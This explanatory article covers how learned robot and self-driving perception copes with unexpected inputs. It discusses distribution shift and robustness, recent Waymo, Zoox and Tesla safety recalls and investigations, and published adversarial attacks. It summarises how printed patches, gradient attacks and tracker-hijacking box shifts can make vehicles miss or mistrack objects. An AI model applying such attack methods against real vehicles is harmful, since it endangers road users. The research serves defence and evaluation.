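# How robots that learn to see, locate themselves and act cope with unexpected inputs

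## What is an unexpected input to a robot?

A robot measures its surroundings with sensors, estimates where it is and what is near it, and then moves. Many robots now use neural networks, trained on recorded or simulated data, for part of this work. An *unexpected input* is a situation, or the sensor data it produces, that the designers did not anticipate and the training data did not include. Examples include fog, a camera that has slipped in its mount, a faulty height sensor, a flooded road, and a pattern printed to mislead the software.

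Other image recognition systems also receive unexpected inputs, but they usually just output a label on a screen. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) distinguished computer vision, which turns images into information, from robotic vision, which turns images into actions. They expected any robot outside the laboratory to encounter objects, textures and conditions missing from its training data. If a detector then mislabels an unknown object with high confidence, the robot acts on the wrong label.

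### One cycle of a delivery drone

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses a drone that delivers packages in a city as its running example. Amazon operates a real delivery drone, the MK30. Suppose such a drone is about to descend into a garden and a clothesline is in the way.

Its cameras record images. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) records acceleration and rotation, while a satellite receiver, a compass, a barometer and perhaps a laser range sensor (lidar) supply position, heading and height. Perception software converts the images into a list of objects and their locations. Amazon says the MK30 uses machine learning in this step to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, and that it can detect clotheslines and trampolines that satellite imagery may have missed.

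The drone also needs a *state estimate*, a running best guess of its own position, speed and orientation. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an extended Kalman filter computes this estimate. The filter predicts the next state from the IMU's readings, compares the prediction with the other sensors' measurements, and corrects it, giving more weight to sensors with smaller expected errors. *PX4 State Estimation* (Riseborough, 2020) lists 24 numbers in that state: four for orientation, three for velocity, three for position, nine for the biases of the IMU and magnetometer, three for the Earth's magnetic field and two for the wind. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, the errors in position and velocity grow too large within a few seconds if the drone uses IMU data alone.

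A planner uses the state estimate and the detected obstacles to select a path around the clothesline. In the design of Sinha and colleagues, it also uses a prediction of how other objects will move. A controller converts the path into propeller speeds. The drone moves, its cameras get a different view, and the cycle begins again. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the robot's actions change what it senses next.

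*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the same cycle as sense, understand, decide and act, and places machine learning in the understanding and deciding stages. PX4's filter uses no learning, but some controllers do. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a single network that maps a quadrotor's state to motor commands in 7 microseconds and recovers the vehicle after somebody throws it upside down at 5 metres per second. As is common, that network depends on a state estimate from a separate component. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) notes that researchers have developed learned controllers almost exclusively with clean inputs, taken from a simulator's ground truth or from accurate state estimation. For such a controller, a bad state estimate is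 an unexpected input, even if every camera image looks ordinary.

According to *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025), most real drone platforms have this modular form, with perception, localisation, planning and control as separate programs that exchange messages. The alternative is an "end-to-end" policy, a single network that maps observations directly to actions. A *policy* is any rule that turns observations into actions. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot arm that folds clothes and washes dishes. *SkyDreamer* (2025) recounts that drone-racing researchers have turned to policies that go from pixel-level input to actions with no explicit state estimate in between.

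*PILOT* (2026) describes modular systems as interpretable but prone to errors and delays that accumulate from stage to stage. End-to-end systems are harder to interpret and verify. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the modules but trains them jointly. When a modular drone receives an unexpected input, an engineer can check its height estimate against the barometer, whereas an end-to-end policy may not contain a height estimate to check.

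### Five kinds of unexpected input

Researchers on automated driving have built several catalogues of "corner cases". *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) divides them into a sensor layer, a content layer and a temporal layer, and the examples in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) include a dead pixel, dirt on the lens, a move from Europe to the United States, and people on a billboard. If one adds attackers, and sorts by cause, five kinds cover most of the ground:

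- *Sensor corruption.* The sensor works but its data are poor, because of raindrops on the lens, low sun or motion blur. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* mentions dust that interfered with the altitude sensors of Amazon's drones in the Arizona desert.
- *Sensor fault.* The device or its software fails. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Lidar readings that wrongly indicated a landing led two MK30s to cut their propellers in mid-air, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).
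- *Changed conditions.* The sensors are fine and the world differs from the training data throughout: night, snow, another country's roads. Wind and a heavy payload belong here too. They may leave the images alone and change how the drone responds to a command.
- *A new situation, correctly sensed.* A dog has seized the package before the drone has let go of it. The detector reports a dog, which is right, and the planner has no suitable behaviour for a dog attached to the payload. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) makes the same separation for cars: in some scenarios the difficulty lies in adapting behaviour, and better perception would not remove it.
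- *Deliberate deception.* Somebody broadcasts false satellite signals (*spoofing*) or puts a misleading pattern in front of the camera (an *adversarial patch*). Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, cite a coloured patch that disabled the part of a self-driving car's software that computes motion from images.

The kinds of unexpected input overlap. Fog is sensor corruption because it degrades the image, but it is also a changed condition for a drone trained only in sunshine. A counterfeit landing marker is a deception, even though the camera reads it correctly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) handles overlaps among attacks with a fixed sequence of questions, in which the first "yes" determines the class. One question is whether the misleading content physically exists in the scene and the sensor reads it correctly, and the next is whether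 the attacker altered the raw signal. The counterfeit marker is classified by the first of these two questions.

Unrelated causes can also have the same effect on the policy. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) makes this point about policies that steer from camera images: glare, blur, dropped frames, brief faults and an attacker with intermittent access can all spoil some frames and leave the rest intact. In one test, the policy received blank frames at two of every seven queries, like those a camera driver produces when it fills in zeros after a timeout. Success on one manipulation task fell from 100% to 51%, about the same drop as under a calibrated attack on the same share of queries. Sorting inputs by cause therefore doesn't rank them by harm, but it is still useful because the remedies differ (an engineer can replace a faulty driver but can't change the weather) and because an attacker,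 unlike an accidental fault, can wait for the moment when a bad frame does the most harm.

Unexpected inputs of all five kinds can be present before a task starts or appear while the robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, separates these two cases. If fog lies over the garden at take-off, it tests whether the drone's training generalises. If the fog rolls in halfway down, the drone also has to adapt and recover.

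### Two ways to say that data are unfamiliar

The standard account is statistical. Let $x$ be an observation and $y$ the correct answer for it, for instance an image and the objects in it. Training data come from a joint distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, data in use come from $p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$, and a *distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Sinha and colleagues illustrate its main forms:

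- *Covariate shift*: $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Engineers train the drone's vision on daytime images and then fly at night. A tree is still a tree, but the images of it are different.
- *Label shift*: $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A pedestrian detector goes to a country with more pedestrians, who look much as they did before.
- *Concept shift*: the relation between $x$ and $y$ changes. The drone's motors wear out, and the command that used to produce a given climb now produces a weaker one.

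Label shift sounds harmless, so an invented example may help. Suppose a blurry upright shape is nine times as common in images with a pedestrian as in images without one. If 1% of the training images contain a pedestrian, the shape is a pedestrian with probability

$$\frac{9 \times 0.01}{9 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%.$$

In a city where 10% of images contain a pedestrian, the same calculation gives a 50% chance that the shape is one. A detector that still uses the proportion from its training data will dismiss the shape, even though pedestrians look exactly as they did in training.

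Usage varies between authors. Hodge and colleagues group label shift and concept shift as *semantic shift*, and count the appearance of a new class as label shift. They note that one change can produce both covariate and semantic shift, as when a hospital robot that used to deal with staff begins to deal with patients. Policies that learn by trial and error have no labels $y$. For these, Hodge and colleagues separate *sensory* shifts, which alter what the robot observes, from shifts in the dynamics, such as a change in tyre friction. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) adds that a shift may change which actions are feasible.

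All of this describes populations, so it suits asking how much a detector's average error will rise over a winter of flights. It is much less help with the single image in front of the drone now. For that, Sinha and colleagues propose a complementary view they call *functional uncertainty*, which concerns the inputs for which a particular model is competent.

The two views classify some inputs differently. A model can fail without any shift, because a finite training set represents rare inputs badly even when $p_{\text{test}} = p_{\text{train}}$. Hodge and colleagues give three examples for a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the detector was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside those conditions, but the training set holds too few pictures of it. A third sign was in the training data, but the model failed to learn it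 because of how the developers tuned the training. The detector may misread all three, though only the Chinese sign involves a move to a new domain. A model can also work despite a shift. Night changes every pixel, but a detector may still find a lit aircraft easily.

### Why judge the whole robot?

Sinha and colleagues argue that competence should be measured by the performance of the complete robot, such as how well a drone lands, rather than by the accuracy of its detector. Suppose the detector misses an unfamiliar breed of bird far away and then misses a nearby tree. A test of the detector alone would weight these errors equally, but missing the tree is far more likely to cause a collision.

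They have other reasons. A detector's test set consists of independent images, whereas a drone's images come in long correlated runs: the training set may mix every kind of weather, and a given trip usually has one. A few scattered misses may be tolerable when the same number in a row would not be. The rest of the robot can also make up for a weak component, since a second sensor may register the tree that the camera missed. And a robot must always do *something*. A classifier can decline to answer; a drone in the air with an untrustworthy detector has to land or carry on in a reduced mode, and the landing spot must not be a busy road. (Whether a robot can notice in time that its detector has become untrustworthy is a separate problem.)

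The paper is a research agenda with imagined examples and no supporting experiment. The bird and the tree seem uncontroversial to me, but the approach has a practical drawback. By the paper's own account, reliable robots rarely fail as a whole, even when their learned parts err often, so anyone who counts only crashes will wait a long time for data. Component errors are plentiful and easy to collect, so engineers will go on measuring them. The argument does establish that an error count must be weighted by consequences before it can serve as a measure of safety.

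### Three meanings of "robust"

The same ambiguity runs through the word *robust*. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes under consideration, and a tolerance. In slightly simplified notation, the target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if

$$d\left(T,\; T_{M=m}\right) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

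where $T_{M=m}$ is the target after somebody sets the modifier to $m$, $d$ measures the distance between the two, $D$ is the domain and $\alpha$ the tolerance. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the robustness rules in the EU's AI Act, boils this down to a pair of questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what? For robots, people give at least three answers to "of what".

In much machine learning work, robustness means that a model's output changes little when its input changes a little. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes a strict version, *certified robustness*, which guarantees a stable classification for any input within a set range. Control engineers more often mean that the physical system stays stable, so after a gust or a bad reading, the drone's tilt, speed and position remain near their intended values or return to them. To the customer, robustness means that the package arrives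 and nobody gets hurt.

A robot can easily have one of these without the others. A drone with a spoofed satellite position can hover steadily over the wrong garden. A detector's output can flicker from frame to frame, yet the delivery succeeds because the planner smooths over the gaps. A steady output can even be the fault, as when a child steps under the drone and the network's commands barely change when they should. Calling a robot "robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the three was measured, and against which changes.

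### Adversarial examples and the norm bound

Much of the research on robust neural networks concerns one narrow kind of change. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model errs. In the usual formulation the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$ and looks for the one that does most damage within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$:

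$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. Such a $\delta$ is a *norm-bounded perturbation*. With the $L_\infty$ norm, the bound means that no single pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Fog, a blank frame and a printed patch all break that limit, since each can change some pixels by a large amount. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which concerns forecasting models and no robots, accordingly treats training against generic $L_\infty$ attacks as a separate thing from training on explicit sensor faults such as spikes.

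## What has gone wrong with vehicles already in service?

Vehicles on American roads have had trouble with flood water, closed freeway lanes, dead traffic lights, smoke and glare since late 2023. Nobody has reported an attacker in any of these cases, and none of them looks like a small, bounded change to an image's pixels.

Much of the evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report, which NHTSA publishes. The company writes the report itself, so the account is first-hand but not neutral. Recalled robotaxis rarely need to visit a garage, because Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company) and Zoox (Amazon's) own their fleets and can send new software to every car or restrict where and when the cars drive. In their reports, the companies estimate that 100% of the recalled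 vehicles have the defect, as expected when all the vehicles run the same software.

This section separates two kinds of failure. In a *failure to sense*, the software detects something important too late or not at all, while in a *failure to respond*, it detects it but then acts unsuitably. Waymo and Zoox left the cause field of the recall form blank in their three 2026 recalls described below, so the classification of those recalls is based on a sentence or two elsewhere in the form.

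### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt.

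On this account, the car detected the hazard but failed to respond properly. Waymo also says that on faster roads its vehicles may slow for a potentially impassable flooded lane without stopping. The reason is not public. The planner may have rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than driving into the water. Or the software may have detected the water but misjudged its depth, in which case the failure was partly in sensing. Human drivers also misjudge the depth of floodwater, as Electrek (2026) pointed out.

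Waymo acted the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These measures apparently did not change the car's own judgement, so a car that meets a flood nobody predicted may behave much as before. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. NHTSA replied that the company must submit an amended report describing the final remedy. The San Antonio car may not have been an isolated case. Electrek reported that flooding caught Waymo's cars there twice within two weeks, and that the company paused service across the city.

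An earlier Waymo recall was similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then moved off while the lights were still flashing. The cars had evidently detected the bus at first, since they stopped for it. Waymo updated the software on all of them.

### Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area

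Roadworks are common, but their layout changes constantly and does not match the map. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, encountered signs closing freeway ramps for planned construction. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs and drove past them into the construction zones. This was a sensing failure, specifically one of recognition, but it is unclear from the report whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected them and labelled them wrongly.

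Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Despite these measures, on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second explanation applies, a car may have detected the cones but driven between them because its software ranked another hazard as more serious. In its report, Waymo doesn't say which explanation applies to which car. At least one of the cars in these incidents carried a passenger, who feared for their life, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

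The remedy addresses both explanations. New software recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, which helps even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone. The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

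Seven cars made the error on one day. Seven such mistakes by human drivers would be close to independent, but robotaxis running identical software are likely to repeat the same mistake at the same arrangement of cones until somebody intervenes.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars correctly detected that the lights were off. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and that the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

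A Waymo car at a traffic signal that has lost power occasionally requests confirmation from a human before it proceeds. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed them in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

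The arithmetic of a queue shows how quickly this can happen. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and staff answer them at a lower rate $\mu$, the backlog after a time $t$ is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait six minutes. At 95 requests a minute, there would have been no lasting backlog. A test with one car at one dark signal would never reveal the problem, because each car's behaviour is reasonable taken alone.

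Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The power cut also disabled mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) attributes the wider danger to robotaxis that lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo does not mention the networks, so nobody outside the company can tell how many cars were in a queue and how many had no connection. A commentary from CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, says some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

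During the power cut Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars presumably now send fewer confirmation requests, although Waymo did not publish how many they had sent or how many it expects to remove. The change could also let a car make an error at a dark junction that a confirmation request would have caught.

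### Smoke at a fire in Las Vegas

Zoox's case involves a fleet of 105 vehicles and a single event. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, in Las Vegas according to Quartz (2026). Firefighters had not yet closed the road with cones. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed out, and the emergency crew put cones across two of the three lanes.

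Smoke hides whatever is behind it and is also a sign that the car should stay away. A car can cope with the blocked view and still miss that sign, for instance if its software filters out smoke as noise. The Zoox car's hard braking suggests that it eventually detected something, but the report does not include what it detected. Nor does it include the root cause, which Zoox investigated between 22 June and 8 July.

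Zoox first strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. The version of the report that NHTSA received on 8 July promised new software, which Zoox released to the whole fleet on 15 July. The company says the update enhances an existing ability to detect smoke, so the designers had anticipated smoke to some extent. This smoke may have been thicker than they had planned for, or the car may usually have relied on cones, which were missing.

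Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. But a week before the recall became public, the top US vehicle-safety official had spoken of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. The person at the wheel must pay attention and take over when the software cannot cope. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver.

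NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which vehicles may have failed to cope with reduced visibility from common conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear for itself, so ordinary rain may not count because the vehicle has wipers.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the regulator reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. It adds that in further crashes, revealed by Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software therefore missed both an obstacle and the fact that its own view was poor. The second failure is especially harmful in a supervised system because the driver may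 not know that it is time to intervene. One of the nine crashes, on 28 November 2023, was fatal, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* identifies the victim as a pedestrian.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Also in 2024, Tesla made the alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision.

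NHTSA has also asked about Tesla's claim that "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare on the cameras, and about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla posted that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions, and NHTSA has asked whether this matches what the company has seen in tests.

The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will examine six more incidents. The July letter contained 24 questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on the details of each crash and the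 design of the alerts. NHTSA refers to an "alleged defect" in its documents and has not established that one exists.

### How do these cases compare with crash rates?

A failure rate can't be calculated for any of these incidents. The construction recall lists thirteen failures but not the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly. Waymo's account of the power cut includes 7,000 successful crossings but no count of the stalled cars.

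Electrek (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study that found Waymo's cars had statistically significantly lower crash rates than human drivers over 56.7 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, which is a conflict of interest, but peer review offers some protection against that. The finding is good evidence that the fleet's ordinary driving is safer than people's. Incidents such as a flooded car and some misread cones do not show that robotaxis crash more than humans do.

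However, this crash rate isn't enough to judge how the cars handle unexpected inputs. Waymo reported over 100 million driverless miles by December 2025, so the study's miles probably predate every Waymo incident described here. A crash rate also leaves out most of what went wrong, because it doesn't count a car that blocks a junction or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything.

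Rare conditions also have little effect on an average crash rate. Suppose that one mile in a million includes a flooded road and that a car crashes on one in ten of those miles. Over 56.7 million miles, there would be about 57 flooded miles and six crashes, or one extra crash per ten million miles. The fleet's overall crash rate would barely change, even though the car would be very dangerous in a flood.

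Waymo's rate can't be transferred to Tesla either, because FSD has a human supervisor and different sensors. The nine crashes can't be judged against all 3.2 million vehicles, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD, and fewer still use it in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Even with that mileage, the crash count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

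## Why do findings about image classifiers not carry over?

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, programs that assign one label to one image. A typical experiment takes a test image $x_i$ with the correct label $y_i$ and lets an attacker change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier $f$ passes if no permitted change $\delta$ makes its label wrong. Its *robust accuracy* is the share of $N$ test images on which it passes:

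$$A_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big].$$

Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers use the gradient to search for a harmful one. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the model's loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each step. Either search can miss a harmful change, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high.

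The image classifier experiment assumes that each image can be treated separately, that the attacker can alter every pixel slightly, that the output is a label, that the alteration doesn't change the correct label, and that accuracy is a good measure of performance. Each of these assumptions can fail for a robot.

### When the right answer changes

Suppose the camera on a robot arm slips by 3 degrees while it faces a cup 1 m away. The image still shows a cup, so a classifier should still output "cup". But the cup's apparent position moves sideways by

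$$1\ \text{m} \times \tan 3^\circ \approx 5\ \text{cm},$$

which is enough for a gripper to close on empty air. For an object 30 m in front of a car, the same rotation produces an error of about 1.6 m.

When a robot arm is reaching for a cup and the camera image changes, the correct movement depends on why it changed. If the camera slipped, the cup is still in the same place and the arm should move as before, but if somebody pushed the cup 5 cm along the table, the arm should reach 5 cm further. The cup looks much the same in both images, so the robot can tell the two cases apart only by using the background or another sensor. Training a classifier to ignore small rotations is sensible, but the same training could teach an arm to reach for the place where the cup used to be.

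### Changes that a camera can record

In the classifier experiment, the attacker edits the image itself. An attacker who has not broken into the robot's computer must instead change something in front of the camera. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for the detectors in self-driving cars, therefore considers patterns on an object, projected onto it or placed near it, and excludes edits to the digital image.

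Engineers who test such cars seem to agree. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reviewed test methods with industry practitioners, who doubted the relevance of a method that perturbs pixels directly, because real cameras may not capture such changes. But they considered a misleading pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant. They had already seen ordinary clothing colours cause a detector to miss people who blended into the background.

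A printed pattern is free of the limit $\varepsilon$, but it has to work at many distances and angles. Researchers therefore usually look for a pattern $p$ that does well on average:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\big[L(M(p,s))\big],$$

where $s$ is the object's size in the image, $S$ is the distribution from which the researchers draw that size, $M(p,s)$ is the resulting image, and $L$ is low when the detector makes the desired error. The choice of $S$ looks like a technical detail, but it turned out to matter a great deal for stop signs.

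### Outputs and scores

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, applied the FGSM and PGD attacks to small robot cars that drive at 1 to 2 metres per second. The cars' network outputs the coordinates of a target point on the road. The horizontal coordinate determines the steering and the vertical one influences the speed. There is no label for an attack to change, so the researchers measured how far the steering departed from normal. The same departure might be harmless on a wide straight road but take the car off the track in a bend.

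An object detector outputs both a label and a location. *AdROD* counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it, or draws its box in the wrong place. A test of labels alone would miss a misplaced box, which may cause a planner to steer around the wrong patch of road.

Robust accuracy also does not measure delay, yet a command that would have been correct a moment earlier can be harmful if it arrives late. The cars of Nguyen and colleagues must turn an image into a motor command within 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 2 metres per second travels 20 cm. Because PGD ran inside the car's control loop, it slowed image processing as well as disturbing the steering.

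Researchers therefore score driving by its results. *AD$^2$* (2026) combines traffic infractions with the share of the route completed. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also distinguishes between cars that leave the road, collide, take the wrong route, or stop and fail to move on. Driving off the road is usually a worse failure than getting stuck.

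An "attack success rate" can hide such differences. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patterns against four end-to-end planners. On one recorded drive, a random pattern had a 100% success rate against one planner, yet the planner's collision rate did not change. The study treats that score as spurious.

Comparing a model's answers with recorded drives is not enough either, because the model's errors don't change the images it sees next. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text that driving models receive along with their images, and tested the models in simulation, where their errors could affect what happened next. Many deviations led to new collisions or to driving in the wrong lane. But in some runs, the deviation masked a failure that the undisturbed model would have had. *ReasonBreak* interprets this as a sign that driving is sensitive to small deviations, not as a benefit of the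 attack.

### Why a missed detection need not mean a missed car

A car with separate software modules rarely acts on a single detection. A *tracker* links the detections from successive frames into one track per object, and the planner uses the tracks. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual rules. The tracker creates a track once the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes it after $R$ consecutive frames without a match. While the track exists, a Kalman filter predicts the object's position.

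Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 30% of frames, each miss is independent of the others, and the tracker drops a car after six misses in a row. The probability that a given run of six frames contains only misses is

$$0.3^6 \approx 0.0007.$$

A camera records many runs of six frames, though. At 30 frames per second, the tracker would lose the car about once a minute on average and usually pick it up again within about a second. With $R = 60$, which Jia and colleagues cite as a recommended setting for this frame rate, the tracker would practically never delete the track because of independent misses.

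An adversarial patch breaks this protection because it stays in view. If it fools the detector in one frame, it will probably also fool it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. In the extreme case, all 30 misses in 100 frames are consecutive. The miss rate is still 30%, but a tracker with $R = 6$ is now certain to drop the car. Low sun can have the same effect.

Jia and colleagues calculated that, with $R = 60$, an attacker who only erases detections would need to succeed in more than 98% of frames, and they knew of no attack that came close to that rate. If the frames were independent, even a success rate of 59 in 60 would produce 60 successes in a row only about 36% of the time.

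They also showed that an attacker can exploit the tracker's own corrections. Their attack replaced the detected box with a slightly shifted one. The tracker calculated a false velocity from the shifted box and moved the track away from the real car. When correct detections resumed, they no longer matched that track. The false track could then persist for $R$ frames, or two seconds, while the real car stayed untracked for $H$ frames, or 0.2 seconds.

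In 20 recorded clips, Jia and colleagues' attack needed to fool only two or three frames in a row on average. With three fooled frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while an attack that only erased bounding boxes succeeded at most 25% of the time. They edited recorded video, so their experiment shows a tracking error but not whether a car would have crashed. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes attacks over time as a threat that single-image models do not face.

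Some newer trackers carry a learned memory from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulated attacks on such trackers using optimised blur and noise. Strong detectors filtered out some of this interference, but the little that got through still corrupted the memory. The attacks worked better in crowded scenes, where objects often hide one another and the tracker relies more on its memory.

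### Stop signs in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run a stop sign. They chose three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and four detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range.

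A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed. It had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a standard controller. The simulation randomly deleted detections at the rates measured on the road.

The attacks had average success rates between 5.2% and 71.2% against the detectors alone, but none made the car cross the stop line at any speed at which it stopped properly without an attack. The attacks worked best at long range, where missing the sign does little harm as long as the car detects it later. Under one attack, a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. The car needed about 15 m to stop from 30 mph, and the tracker had already registered the sign by that distance.

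Wang, Luo and their co-authors traced part of the problem to $S$. Earlier attackers had drawn the sign's size uniformly from a range, but a car at constant speed covers half of the remaining distance while the sign doubles in size, so most frames show a small sign. When the researchers corrected the distribution and concentrated on distances at which a missed sign could still affect braking, violations rose from 0% to about 70% on average. The original 0% was therefore largely due to attacks designed for the wrong distribution of sign sizes, and only partly to the car's resilience.

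The zero rate also depended on the car and the object. With gentle braking and the tracker settings of Autoware, another open-source driving system ($H = 3$, $R = 5$), one of the original attacks caused violations in half of the runs at 35 mph, but it caused none with hard braking. In tests with pedestrians wearing printed T-shirts, the original attack led to collisions in about 47% of runs and the redesigned one in about 82%.

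The method may also have made the car look more resistant to attack than it would be. Within each distance band, the simulation drew every miss independently, which is the assumption that helps a tracker most. A real patch would probably cause longer runs of misses. On the other hand, the attackers had full knowledge of the detectors. The researchers left tests on real driving systems to later work. They suggested checking the camera's detections against lidar, which could make an attack harder, but they did not consider this a fundamental defence.

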